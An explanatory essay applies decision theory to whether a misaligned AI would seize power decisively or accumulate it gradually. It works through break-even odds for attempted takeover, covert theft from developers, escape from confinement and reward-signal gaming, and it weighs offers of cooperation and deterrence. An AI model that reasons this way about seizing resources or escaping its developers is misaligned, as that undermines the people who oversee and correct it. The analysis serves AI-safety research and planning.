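# Would a capable, goal-directed AI prefer gradual, low-variance accumulation of power to decisive action?

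## The question and the terms it needs

Power-seeking by AI is a central subject in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. An AI system is *misaligned* when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. A misaligned system could have good reason to want money, computing capacity and influence over people, because these help with many goals. It might accumulate them slowly, by earning an income, becoming indispensable or quietly copying itself onto other computers, or it might stake everything on a single attempt to take control. People who plan for AI risk care which route it would prefer, since slow accumulation gives them more chances to notice and respond. The answer depends on how the system values gambles, how long it is willing to wait and the odds it faces. Economists, decision theorists and evolutionary biologists have studied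 parts of this problem for reasons unrelated to AI.

### A secure share or an attempt on everything

Suppose an AI system can keep working for its developers and receive control of 1% of the world's resources in return. There is a 95% chance that people keep to this arrangement and a 5% chance that the system ends up with nothing. Alternatively, the system can try to seize everything, with a 20% chance of success. If it succeeds, it controls 100% of the world's resources. If it fails, its developers delete it.

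*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a 2011 talk by Salamon on joint work with the researcher Carl Shulman, describes a choice with the same structure. An AI confined to a box estimates that an escape attempt has an 80% chance of winning it the universe and a 20% chance of ending in capture and shutdown. If it cooperates instead, it gets a reward, shown on the slide as a lollipop. Salamon assumed that the AI has a *utility function*, a numerical scale of how much it values each outcome, and that it maximises *expected utility*. To do this, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the larger total.

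The same rule applies to the 1% share. Let u(x) be the utility of controlling a fraction x of the world's resources, and fix the scale so that u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. An attempt that succeeds with probability p then has expected utility p, and the arrangement has expected utility 0.95 × u(0.01). The system prefers the attempt when

p > 0.95 × u(0.01)

and the right-hand side is its *break-even probability*. Everything turns on how much of the utility of owning the whole world the system would already get from owning a hundredth of it.

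If utility is proportional to resources, u(0.01) is 0.01 and the break-even probability is a little under 1%. Such a system is *risk-neutral* about resources, meaning it values a gamble at its expected resources. The attempted seizure yields an expected 20% of the world, so the system would give it up only for a sure offer of at least 20%. This threshold is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*.

A *risk-averse* system values a gamble below its expected amount. If its utility function is u(x) = √x, each further unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, which economists call *diminishing marginal utility*. The certainty equivalent of the attempt then drops to 4% of the world, and the break-even probability rises to 9.5%. A *risk-seeking* system values a gamble above its expected amount. If u(x) = x², the certainty equivalent is 45% of the world, and the system would prefer the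 attempt to the arrangement even with a one in ten thousand chance of success.

The square-root system is risk-averse, but it still attempts the seizure because doing so has the higher expected utility (20% against 9.5%). It would decline only if controlling the first hundredth of the world gave it more than 21% of the utility of controlling all of it. We can therefore predict very little from an AI's risk aversion unless we also know how sharply its utility curve bends and how large the prize is relative to the alternative.

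The *variance* of a gamble is the average squared distance of its outcomes from their mean, so it measures how widely they scatter. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the outcomes. The attempted seizure has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points of the world's resources, and the arrangement has one of about 0.2. Variance is a property of an option, unlike risk aversion, which is a property of an agent. An agent that maximises expected utility avoids spread-out gambles only to the extent that its utility curve flattens, and has no separate dislike of variance. It may rank two gambles with the same mean and variance differently, because variance doesn't distinguish outcomes above the mean from those below it.

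### Gradual is not the same as low-variance

*Decisive action* is one move, or a short series, that stakes much of what an agent has on gaining lasting control. *Gradual accumulation* means gaining resources and influence in many small steps, lawful or covert. Either route can have high or low variance, as some invented cases with a prize of 100 units show.

| Route and spread | Example | Expected gain | Standard deviation |
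|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual, low variance | 100 separate lawful ventures worth 1 unit each; each has a 1% chance of failing, and a failure costs only that unit | 99 | 1 |
| Gradual, high variance | 100 covert thefts of 1 unit each; each has a 1% chance of discovery, and discovery costs everything | 37 | 48 |
| Decisive, low variance | One bid for all 100 units with a 99% chance of success | 99 | 10 |
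| Decisive, high variance | One bid for all 100 units with a 50% chance of success | 50 | 50 |

Small steps reduce variance only when a failure at one step leaves the others intact. Both gradual agents have a 1% chance of failure at each of a hundred steps. If one of the lawful agent's ventures fails, the other ninety-nine are unaffected. The thief loses everything if a single theft fails, and its chance of completing all hundred is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

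The outcomes of the 99% bid vary more than those of the lawful ventures. Relative to its expected gain, though, the bid varies less than the 1% share that looked safe. Its standard deviation is about 10% of its mean, compared with 23% for the share, which depends on an arrangement that people have a 95% chance of keeping.

A decisive move's chance of success depends largely on the agent's lead over everyone who might stop it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead, in technology and other respects, large enough to permit complete world domination. An AI with such a lead could act decisively at low risk. Bostrom saw a serious possibility that one project would get that far ahead, especially if progress became explosive once the AI was doing most of the work of improving itself. The AI researcher Paul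 Christiano doubted this, arguing in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world.

An agent can also accumulate power gradually and then act decisively. Kaj Sotala (2016) pointed out in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that an AI which had gradually acquired a great deal of power could later find a way to make itself far more powerful. Bostrom's takeover scenario includes covert preparation before the open strike. An AI that is quietly accumulating power may therefore be planning a later strike, so we can infer its attitude to risk only from how it chooses among the options it has at a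 given moment.

Sotala (2018) suggested in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* that a system that turns on its developers might aim only for room to act on its own and to fend off takeovers by stronger AIs, rather than for control of the whole world. Even that limited aim could be disastrous for people. Sotala coined the term "major strategic advantage" for a lead that falls short of world domination but is big enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society.

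*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses similar terms to distinguish paths to catastrophe for humanity. On the "decisive" hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes human extinction or an irreversible decline. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions from AI weaken institutions, markets and social trust until a further shock causes a collapse. This distinction leaves open what any AI prefers. The accumulative path does not require an AI that wants power, since disinformation, cyberattacks and surveillance by people using AI could together do the damage. An agent that had accumulated resources for decades might still cause a catastrophe of the decisive kind.

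### Patience, resources and final goals

Patience is separate from risk attitude. Suppose a system can have either 50 units of resources today or 100 units in ten years, both with certainty. If it discounts the future by 10% a year, the later 100 units are worth about 35 to it now, so it takes the 50. Because neither option involves risk, this choice shows that the system is impatient but not whether it is risk-averse.

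Impatience can push towards either route. It may favour a quick seizure over slow growth, but it can also rule a seizure out. Salamon's example was a system that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape, because escaping would take several seconds. (Such a system would be tricky to build, Salamon added, since it might hack the clock by which it measures its seconds.)

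Risk attitudes also concern a particular good, and agents seldom want resources for their own sake. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) shows that if resources give an agent new options and nothing else changes, the best expected value it can achieve cannot fall. But acquiring resources in practice takes time, changes the environment and can provoke a response, so whether more resources are worth having depends on the agent's goal and environment.

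Salamon used an artificial family of goals to show how an AI's final goal determines its attitude to resources. The AI's utility is the number of copies of some genome in the universe, up to a cap of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe has room for all the copies, so the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth to a 10% chance of the whole universe. If n is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the 10% chance.

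Salamon thought the interesting case was the one where n is much larger still. Such an AI might stake everything on some very improbable physics that would open up vastly greater resources. Yet it could be fairly risk-averse about ordinary resources, because owning twice as much of the universe would not make it twice as good at physics experiments. All these AIs value copies the same way until they reach their caps, but they differ greatly in what they would risk for resources.

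The two levels are easy to confuse because they can produce nearly identical choices. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI that would take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing because resources have diminishing marginal utility for it. This AI is still maximising expected utility. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone who prefers 30 sure units of a good to an even chance of 100 or none, although every unit adds the same utility. That person is averse to risk in the final good itself and is not maximising expected utility. An AI could have either trait, and a developer who saw it turn down a gamble would not know which.

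### Two opening positions

In *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, the abstract for the same 2011 work, Shulman observed that AIs with very different goals would all find resources useful. If people had secure control of those resources, an AI would have reason to comply with their requests almost regardless of its goals. A sufficiently powerful AI could take the resources instead. Shulman focused on intermediate cases, where an AI would be quite unsure of winning a conflict, and argued that diverse utility functions would then lead to risk aversion about resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Such a risk-averse AI would accept a credible offer of cooperation unless it thought victory very likely.

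Salamon pointed out that people are like this too. The legal scholar Richard Posner had described asking people to choose between a certain, happy life in the United States and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol (10^100) years. Most apparently chose the ordinary life. Salamon would have taken the gamble, but expected that even people willing to take it would refuse if the chance were small enough.

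In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists reasons why a human group with a decisive strategic advantage might decline to use it, and checks whether each would hold back an AI. One reason is diminishing returns. A person will typically not bet all their capital on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. Both bets leave the expected holding unchanged, so a risk-neutral agent would be indifferent and a risk-averse one would refuse. Bostrom argues that an AI need not have diminishing returns of this sort, and might therefore be more likely to take a risky course that had some chance of giving it control of the world. He says the same of three other traits that human decision makers often have and an artificial agent may lack: risk aversion beyond what diminishing returns explain, the habit of settling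 for what is good enough, and moral prohibitions.

A commenter on Grace's post, writing as Larks, applied this to the years after 1945 when only the United States had nuclear weapons. The country would probably have declined a gamble with a 50% chance of global hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction. An AI with no risk aversion and no moral rules might have thought it worthwhile.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Shulman's claim is about most utility functions, and Bostrom's is about what is possible, so an AI that gambles on taking over the world could be one of Shulman's exceptions. Neither claim settles how common such exceptions will be among the AIs people actually train.

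Bostrom was also asking about an AI that already holds a decisive strategic advantage, while Shulman was asking about one that might well lose. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar distinction. It says small payments could keep a risk-averse AI from rebelling as long as rebellion has a real chance of failure, but not once success is nearly certain.

The arithmetic of the 1% share supports this. A system that likes resources cannot get more utility from 1% of the world than from all of it, however sharply its utility curve bends. If it regards a broken promise and a failed seizure as equally bad, the chance of success at which it would break even on a seizure therefore cannot exceed 95%, the chance that people keep the arrangement. With a 99% chance of success, it would attempt the seizure even if it were extremely averse to resource risk. Salamon recognised in the talk that no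 deal is possible once an AI is more likely to escape than people are to keep their word.

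## How diminishing returns create risk aversion

The system with square-root utility would get 10% of the utility of holding the whole world from securely holding 1% of it, which was too little to stop it from attempting a seizure. With other utility curves, the share could be anywhere from almost 0% to almost 100%, so predicting what an AI would do requires knowing the shape of its curve and having some account of where that shape comes from.

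### Measuring how sharply a curve bends

An agent that controls resources w has utility u(w). This function is *concave* if a straight line joining any two points on its graph never rises above the graph between them. The expected utility of a gamble between two amounts lies on the line joining their points. The utility of getting the gamble's expected amount for certain lies on the graph, at or above the line. So an agent with a concave utility function likes the sure amount at least as much as the gamble. By Jensen's inequality, the same holds for gambles with any number of outcomes. A *convex* function curves the other way, so the agent prefers the gamble.

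The second derivative u''(w), the rate at which the slope changes, looks like a natural measure of the bend. But if we multiply a utility function by ten, its second derivative grows tenfold while the agent's choices stay the same. Crawford (1991), in *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion*, a set of lecture notes, gives this as the reason to divide by the slope u'(w). The result is the *coefficient of absolute risk aversion*, named after the economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt:

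A(w) = −u''(w) / u'(w)

Multiplying the coefficient of absolute risk aversion by w gives the coefficient of *relative risk aversion*, which is the useful measure when the stakes of a gamble are a proportion of what the agent owns.

In *Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (1964, reprinted 2013), Pratt connected risk aversion to the premium an agent would pay to avoid a risk. Paying a small premium c reduces the agent's utility by about c × u'(w). Bearing a small gamble with mean zero and variance σ² reduces its expected utility by about ½σ² × (−u''(w)). The two losses are equal when c is about ½σ² × A(w), so an agent with twice the coefficient would pay about twice the premium to avoid the same gamble.

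The coefficient of risk aversion at an agent's current wealth works only for small gambles. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, proposed a separate measure for agents who pay proportionally higher premiums as risks get larger. An attempt to seize everything is about as large as a gamble can be, and its outcomes span the whole utility curve, so the coefficient may be a poor guide to how the agent would judge it.

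Comparing two agents over gambles of every size requires a stronger condition. Crawford proves that if one agent's coefficient of absolute risk aversion is at least as high as another's at every level of wealth, then its certainty equivalent for every gamble is no higher. The converse also holds. Many pairs of agents fail this condition because one agent's utility curve bends more sharply at low wealth and the other's at high wealth. In those cases, neither agent is more risk-averse overall, and which is more likely to gamble depends on what each stands to lose.

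### Break-even points for five curves

Now let w be a share of all the world's resources, from 0 to 1. An agent can keep a safe share s, or it can try to take everything and succeed with probability p. Failure leaves it with nothing. The attempt's expected utility is p × u(1) + (1 − p) × u(0). Setting this equal to u(s) and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = [u(s) − u(0)] / [u(1) − u(0)]

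Adding a constant to u, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the break-even probability p* unchanged because the constants cancel. If people keep their side of an arrangement only with probability q, and the agent otherwise gets nothing, the break-even probability falls to q × p*.

| Utility function | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion | p* for s = 0.01% | p* for s = 1% | p* for s = 10% |
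|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: w | 0 | 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |
| Square root: √w | 1/(2w) | 1/2 | 1% | 10% | 32% |
| Logarithmic: ln(1 + 1,000,000w) | about 1/w | about 1 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| CARA: 1 − e^(−100w) | 100 | 100w | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| Capped: w up to 1%, then flat | 0 below the cap | 0 below the cap | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The logarithmic figures depend heavily on the million in the formula, which makes returns start to diminish at around a millionth of the world. If we replace it with a hundred, the break-even probability for a 1% share drops from 67% to 15%. Calling an AI's utility "logarithmic" therefore tells us little until we know the scale. (The plain function ln(w), which also serves as a rule for growing wealth over repeated gambles, is minus infinity at zero, so an agent with that curve would never accept any chance of ending with nothing.)

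CARA stands for *constant absolute risk aversion*. Its general formula is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where α is the absolute coefficient. If the agent already owns w and gains x, the exponential term becomes e^(−αw) × e^(−αx). Existing wealth multiplies every option by the same factor and drops out of the comparison, so a rich CARA agent accepts exactly the gambles a poor one does. With the square-root and logarithmic curves, the absolute coefficient falls as wealth rises, and the agent becomes readier to risk any given sum.

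A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per dollar values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38. This fits the worked example in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), in which such an agent prefers the gamble to a sure $37 but takes a sure $39 instead.

CARA utility also has a ceiling. With α = 0.01, a sure $500 gives the agent 99.3% of its maximum possible utility, and it values an even chance of unlimited wealth at only $69. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends CARA as a training target partly because an agent with unbounded utility will always accept some gamble if the prize is big enough. A square-root agent with $500 would stake it all on a one-in-a-million chance of anything over $500 trillion. An agent with utility ln(1 + w), which is also unbounded, would take the same odds only for a number of dollars with about 2.7 million digits, which is more than any physical prize could be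 worth.

The scale of α matters as much as the ceiling. *Risk-Averse AIs* also considers an agent with an α of 0.000001. This agent is nearly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001, so someone who tested it only on small gambles would think it was risk-neutral. Yet it values an even chance of unlimited wealth at only about $693,000. With an α of 0.001, an agent turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, which seems only slightly cautious, but it also turns down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

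The table's CARA and logarithmic rows show why Crawford's theorem cannot rank every pair of agents. The two agents behave much alike at a 1% share of the world, since their coefficients of absolute risk aversion cross at about that point. The logarithmic agent is far more cautious at a share of 0.01%, and the CARA agent is far more cautious at 10%.

The capped agent is risk-neutral until it reaches its cap, and past that point no potential gain would lead it to gamble. Its Arrow-Pratt coefficient is zero below the cap because its utility function bends only at the cap. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building this kind of system, whose demands people could satisfy with few resources, if robustly safe AI proves infeasible.

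### Where the curve over resources comes from

Let g(w) be the amount of its goal that an agent can achieve with resources w, and let v be the utility it attaches to that amount. Then u(w) = v(g(w)). Differentiating twice and dividing by the slope, the same step Crawford uses to compare two agents, gives

A_u(w) = A_g(w) + g'(w) × A_v(g(w))

where A_g and A_v are the Arrow-Pratt formula applied to g and v. The first term is the curvature in how resources turn into the goal. The second is the curvature in how the agent values the goal, scaled by how much of the goal an extra unit of resources buys.

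Suppose one AI values every paperclip equally, but the number it can make grows with the square root of its resources, w. A second AI can make paperclips in proportion to its resources, but values them by the square root of their number. Both have utility √w over resources, so they would make the same choices between gambles over resources. But if they were offered either 40 paperclips for certain or an even chance of 100 or none, the first would gamble and the second would take the 40. Increasing returns in production can also cancel diminishing returns in value. An AI whose output grows with the square of its resources, and which values output by its square root, is risk-neutral about resources.

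*Risk-Averse AIs* describes a case without diminishing returns. Each extra unit of resources makes one more paperclip, and the AI values each additional paperclip equally. If the AI knows this and chooses whatever it believes best serves its goal, it must be risk-neutral about resources.

The production side of the curve depends mostly on the world, and it should generally flatten because an agent does the best things first and the best things tend to run out, as Mako Yass (2024) points out in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*. A mining company digs the richest ore first, so each further dollar yields less metal. Yass therefore expected most agents in natural environments to be risk-averse about resources.

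The argument needs projects that an agent can carry out in small pieces. Many projects have a minimum size. Imagine an agent with 30 units of resources whose only worthwhile project costs 60 and produces 100 paperclips. With 30 units it can make nothing. If it bets them on an even chance of doubling, it expects 50 paperclips. This agent seeks risk at 30 units although it values paperclips in a perfectly ordinary, linear way. (The need to survive can create thresholds of a similar kind.)

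Returns also diminish less when resources come in similar units. An AI that has filled one galaxy with paperclip factories can build similar factories in the next and get about the same output. It may face diminishing returns within each galaxy and almost none across galaxies. For an additive goal, such as maximizing the total number of paperclips, returns could diminish over the first small part of the universe and then stay nearly constant. Yass speculates that something similar happens in people. On this view, once someone's own surroundings are as good as they can be made, they value further resources mainly out of concern for everyone else, and that concern is roughly linear in resources.

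### Copies of a genome and strange physics

Salamon's family of AIs, each wanting as many copies of some genome as possible up to a cap of n, isolates the effect of the goal. Let N be the number of copies that the whole universe could hold, and assume that copies are proportional to resources. An AI offered a trillionth of the universe could make N/10^12 copies, so its break-even probability is

p* = min(N/10^12, n) / min(N, n)

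The break-even probability is 100% if n is at most N/10^12, and one in a trillion if n equals N. Even an AI with a seemingly modest cap, a millionth of what the universe could hold, has a break-even probability of one in a million, because the trillionth it has been offered is only a millionth of what it wants. A cap makes an AI cautious only if the offer comes close to meeting the cap.

A real AI could also doubt whether its copies exist or will last, and spend more resources checking and guarding them. Resources beyond the cap would then have some value, but too little to justify much risk. If a trillionth of the universe makes the AI 99% sure of reaching its goal, and the whole universe would make it 99.9% sure, its break-even probability is still 99.1%.

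When n is larger than N, the AI can never reach its cap with ordinary resources. Its curve is then straight over everything it could own, so the formula predicts that it will be as reckless as the AI with n equal to N. Salamon expected improbable physics to make such an AI more cautious, and that physics could dominate its choices. Using the talk's numbers, if the AI gives a probability of 10^-20 to physics that would let it make 10^200 copies, that possibility alone adds 10^180 expected copies. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even one copy per atom would be negligible by comparison.

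An AI that reasons this way values ordinary resources almost entirely as a means of finding and using the strange physics. If the physics exists, an AI with a share w of the universe has some chance π(w) of finding and using it. The AI's utility over resources then has the same shape as π(w), which Salamon expected to flatten as w grows.

A simple model shows how much caution this can deliver. Suppose each unit of resources the AI spends on research has the same small, independent chance of making the discovery. Then

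π(w) = 1 − e^(−λw)

where λ is the number of discoveries the AI could expect to make if it spent the entire universe on the search. This is the CARA curve with λ in place of α. If λ is 100, the break-even probability for a 1% share is 63%. If λ is 1, it is only 1.6%, hardly different from the risk-neutral figure. And if the crucial experiment needs a machine that uses a tenth of the universe, a 1% share is useless and the AI will gamble at any odds. So Salamon's argument succeeds if the physics is cheap to discover relative to what the AI can safely keep.

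A commenter on Yass's post suggested that securing "a few galaxies of resources" for research might take an agent well past diminishing returns. A few galaxies are a tiny part of the universe, so on that estimate an AI would have little use for most of what it could win by gambling for the universe. They are also vastly more than anyone could offer an AI at the outset. The commenter added that the conclusion is less clear if others compete for the resources that the new physics opens up. An AI could then gain a lot from starting with more than its rivals, even after it had enough for the research.

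Relying on this kind of caution is risky for two further reasons. People might forbid an AI to use its share for bizarre experiments, which would make the share almost worthless to it. The reasoning also resembles Pascal's wager, as Salamon said in the talk, and an AI that accepts one such wager is vulnerable to others. If it came to believe that seizing power would slightly improve its odds of some even vaster prize, that could outweigh everything else.

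Goals without a cap also create a mathematical problem, which another commenter on Yass's post raised for both linear and convex agents. Suppose an AI assigns probability 1/2 to being able to make 2 copies, 1/4 to 4 copies, 1/8 to 8 copies, and so on without end. Each possibility adds one expected copy, so the total is infinite. Any plan that preserves some fixed chance of these outcomes, however small, also yields infinitely many expected copies, so expected utility can't rank these plans. Whether such an AI would prefer gradual accumulation or decisive action then depends on how it handles infinities.

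### Would most goals make an AI cautious?

Salamon claimed that "in some sense" most AI systems people could design would have sharply diminishing utility in resources. Salamon accepted the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an AI a drive to acquire resources, but thought the drive was *sublinear*, meaning it grows less than proportionally with the amount of resources. Shulman's claim about diverse utility functions is similar.

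Two kinds of goal support the claim well. Some take few resources to satisfy completely, such as winning a particular chess game or keeping one building standing. Others get harder and harder to advance, such as proving as many theorems as possible. Goals that add up without limit, such as maximizing the total number of paperclips or the total amount of happiness, are the obvious candidates for Shulman's "narrow class of exceptions". If replication keeps returns nearly constant, strange physics is the main remaining factor that could make AIs with these goals cautious about ordinary resources, and that argument depends on how hard the physics is to find.

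The class of exceptions may be narrow or broad, depending on how we count. Suppose, for illustration, that the universe has room for 10^60 copies of Salamon's genome. If every cap from 1 to 10^60 is equally likely, only one AI in a trillion is content with a trillionth of the universe. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, so that a cap between 10 and 100 is as probable as one between 10^50 and 10^51, then 80% of the AIs are content. Letting the caps run up to 10^200 lowers this to 24%. The AIs are the same in each case, and the mathematics doesn't determine which way of counting is correct.

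Counting all possible curves doesn't help either. For every concave function f on the interval from 0 to 1, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, the function 1 − f(1 − w) is convex and has the same endpoints, so each concave curve has exactly one convex partner. Most curves are neither concave nor convex, since they bend one way in some places and the other way elsewhere.

A list of things an AI might value, however long, also doesn't establish the AI's attitude to risk. *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an argument about AI goals in general that counts up the things an AI might want to maximise, such as the expected number of paperclips, staples or pens. Each of these AIs is risk-neutral about its object. But for each object, another possible AI maximises the expected square root of the number, which makes it risk-averse, and another maximises the expected square, which makes it risk-seeking. To know which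 of these an AI will be, we need evidence about the goals that training actually produces.

One commenter on Yass's post gave a different reason to expect powerful AIs to be cautious. A risk-seeking AI would keep gambling until it lost everything, so we would rarely meet one that had accumulated much. Yass was not convinced that this argument applied so generally that we could stop preparing for risk-seeking AIs, because an AI may rarely have the chance to gain a great deal by risking its existence. Even if the argument holds, a risk-seeking AI's first attempt to take over could succeed.

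Even if every goal produced a concave curve, concavity alone would guarantee only that p* is at least s. On a concave curve that starts at zero, a hundredth of the world is worth at least a hundredth of the total utility, but it may be worth no more than that. Shulman expected a 1% offer to hold an AI back unless victory was very likely. For that to happen, the curve has to bend at least as sharply as the table's logarithmic one.

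### When resources matter only to the winner

Competition can make additional resources worth more to those who already have most of them. Suppose each contestant has a strength between 0 and 1, the strongest takes the whole prize, and rivals' strengths are independent and uniformly distributed over that range. Against one rival, an AI of strength w wins with probability w, so it is indifferent to fair gambles over its strength. Against two rivals the probability is w², and against nine it is w^9. An AI with a strength of 0.5 would beat nine rivals about 0.2% of the time. If it took a gamble with equal chances of changing its strength to 1 or 0, it would win half the time. It would prefer to gamble even if its final goal were modest, as long as it needed the prize to achieve that goal.

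*On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) found that contests do not always reward risk. It modelled populations in which only the player with the highest outcome in each group has offspring. Suppose one player in a group of two gets 1 for certain, and the other takes a gamble that also averages 1. A gamble with a two-thirds chance of 1.5 and a one-third chance of 0 wins two-thirds of the time, but one with a one-third chance of 2.5 and a two-thirds chance of 0.25 wins only a third of the time.

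A long shot has a greater advantage in a larger group. Against nine players who all get 1 for certain, a player who takes the gamble on 2.5 still wins a third of the time, well above an equal share of 10%. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that when many sufficiently large groups form at random, evolution selects the option with the best chance of the very highest payoffs. The result is weaker when the whole population competes in one contest. An AI could therefore have a strong reason to seek risk if it has many rivals, but may have no such reason if it has only one serious rival.

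Yass describes a more extreme convex case, in which an AI games its own reward signal and each extra bit of memory doubles the largest reward it can register. If the universe held only 100 bits and the AI was certain of having one, it would risk that bit for any chance above about 1 in 10^30 of getting all 100.

### Risk aversion without a bent curve

An agent can also turn down gambles because it gives extra weight to bad outcomes, even if its utility curve is straight. In *rank-dependent* utility theory, which the economist John Quiggin published in 1982, an outcome's weight depends on its probability and on where it ranks among the gamble's possible outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak later developed a version called *risk-weighted expected utility* as an account of rational choice.

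For a gamble that yields a good outcome with probability p and a bad one otherwise, Buchak's formula is

u(bad) + R(p) × [u(good) − u(bad)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worse outcome and adds the possible gain in utility multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function R rises from R(0) = 0 to R(1) = 1. If R(p) = p, this gives ordinary expected utility. If R(p) is smaller than p, the agent is risk-averse.

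Pettigrew illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. One nature reserve offers 49 new species for certain, and another offers an even chance of 100 or none. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 50 to 49. With R(p) = p^1.5, the even chance gets a weight of about 0.35, so the gamble is worth only about 35 species and the birdwatcher takes the 49.

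The same calculation applies to an AI choosing between a safe share and a gamble for everything. If its utility is linear and R(p) = p², it breaks even on a 1% share when p² = 0.01, which is a 10% chance of success. The square-root agent also breaks even at 10%, and the two agents agree for every safe share s because both break even at p = √s.

They differ on other gambles, and the difference affects what small tests can show about behavior at large stakes. The CARA agent that refused to risk $100 for $110 also refused to risk $1,000 for any sum. An agent with linear utility that gives an even chance of winning a weight of 0.45 also refuses the first gamble, because −100 + 0.45 × 210 is −5.5. But it will risk $1,000 for any gain above about $1,222. The gain it requires grows only in proportion to the possible loss, so a prize as large as the world could easily persuade it to gamble.

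*Risk-Averse AIs* also favours CARA over rank-dependent theories because a sophisticated AI would have less reason to abandon CARA. CARA agents maximise expected utility, so they satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice. Rank-dependent agents can violate the independence axiom, which says that a preference between two options should not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. Critics argue that such violations expose an agent to *money pumps*, series of trades that each look attractive but together leave the agent certainly worse off. Pettigrew nonetheless thinks it is rationally permissible to give extra weight to the worst cases. If an AI came to agree with the critics and dropped the extra weighting but kept its linear utility, its break-even probability for a 1% share would fall from 10% to 1%.

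## Avoiding ruin and reaching a fixed target

An agent can behave cautiously even when its utility curve is straight and it gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. Suppose an AI earns one unit of resources a day, cares only about its total, and expects to keep running for another 1,000 days. It gets one chance to steal 50 units, with a 10% risk that its developers catch it and delete it before it can use them. The expected gain from the theft is 45 units, but the expected loss of future income is 100, so the AI turns the theft down. If it had only 100 days left, it would steal the units, because the expected loss would be only 10.

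Deletion is a form of *ruin*, a state from which an agent cannot recover. Bankruptcy and permanent shutdown are also forms of ruin, and replacement by a newer model can be. Ruin forfeits everything the agent would have gained later, so an agent with a long future has a strong reason to avoid it. But ruin also limits how much an agent can lose, because a deleted AI has nothing more to lose. An agent already close to ruin therefore risks little by gambling.

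### A budget that can run out

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, worked out how these two effects combine. They used a version of the *survival bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards and has to stop if its resources run out. The agent starts with a budget b. A reward R, which may be negative, changes the budget to

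b + max(−b, R)

The budget therefore never falls below zero, and once it reaches zero the agent collects nothing more. The agent aims only to maximise its expected total reward over a fixed number of rounds.

From the agent's point of view, the reward for a round is max(−b, R), which Jarne Ornia and colleagues call the *clipped* reward. A loss of 100 costs an agent with a budget of 10 only 10. The value of having budget b is then

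v(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′) × v(b′)

where E denotes the expected value, b′ is the budget after this round, and the sum runs over budgets above zero. The first term reflects *limited liability*, the same protection that shareholders have when a company fails owing more than it owns. It invites risk because somebody else bears part of the loss. The second term is the value of surviving to play on, and it discourages risk.

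In the main example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's goodwill, and the user ends the conversation if that goodwill runs out. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one.

| Action | Possible rewards | True expected reward | Expected clipped reward with a budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
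| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

With one round left, only the clipped rewards matter. For any budget below 50, the very detailed answer is the best choice, even though it has the worst possible outcome and a lower true expected reward than the moderate answer.

Harsher penalties would not change this. If the penalty for the worst outcome were 1,000,000 instead of 100, an assistant with a budget of 10 would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues concluded that whoever sets the rewards should instead make safe alternatives more attractive. In this case, adding more than 8 to the reward for a neutral outcome would make the assistant ask for more detail. The same reasoning applies to an AI that expects to be deleted if it tries to seize power and fails. Threatening it with a harsher punishment for a more destructive attempt may have no effect,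 but improving what it can expect from cooperating gives it more to lose.

The more rounds remain, the more future earnings the assistant would lose if the conversation ended. Asking for more detail raises the budget by only 1 but cannot end the conversation. Once the budget is above 20, a single moderate answer cannot end it either, and the assistant can earn about 7 a round. A very detailed answer takes the budget from 10 to 20 in one round, with a 5% chance of ruin, while asking for more detail takes ten rounds. The safe route therefore gives up nine rounds of later earnings, or about 63 in total. A 5% chance of losing T rounds at 7 each is an expected loss of 0.35 × T, which exceeds 63 when T is more than about 180. This rough estimate fits the optimal strategy that Jarne Ornia and colleagues computed, in which the assistant stops taking the risk somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

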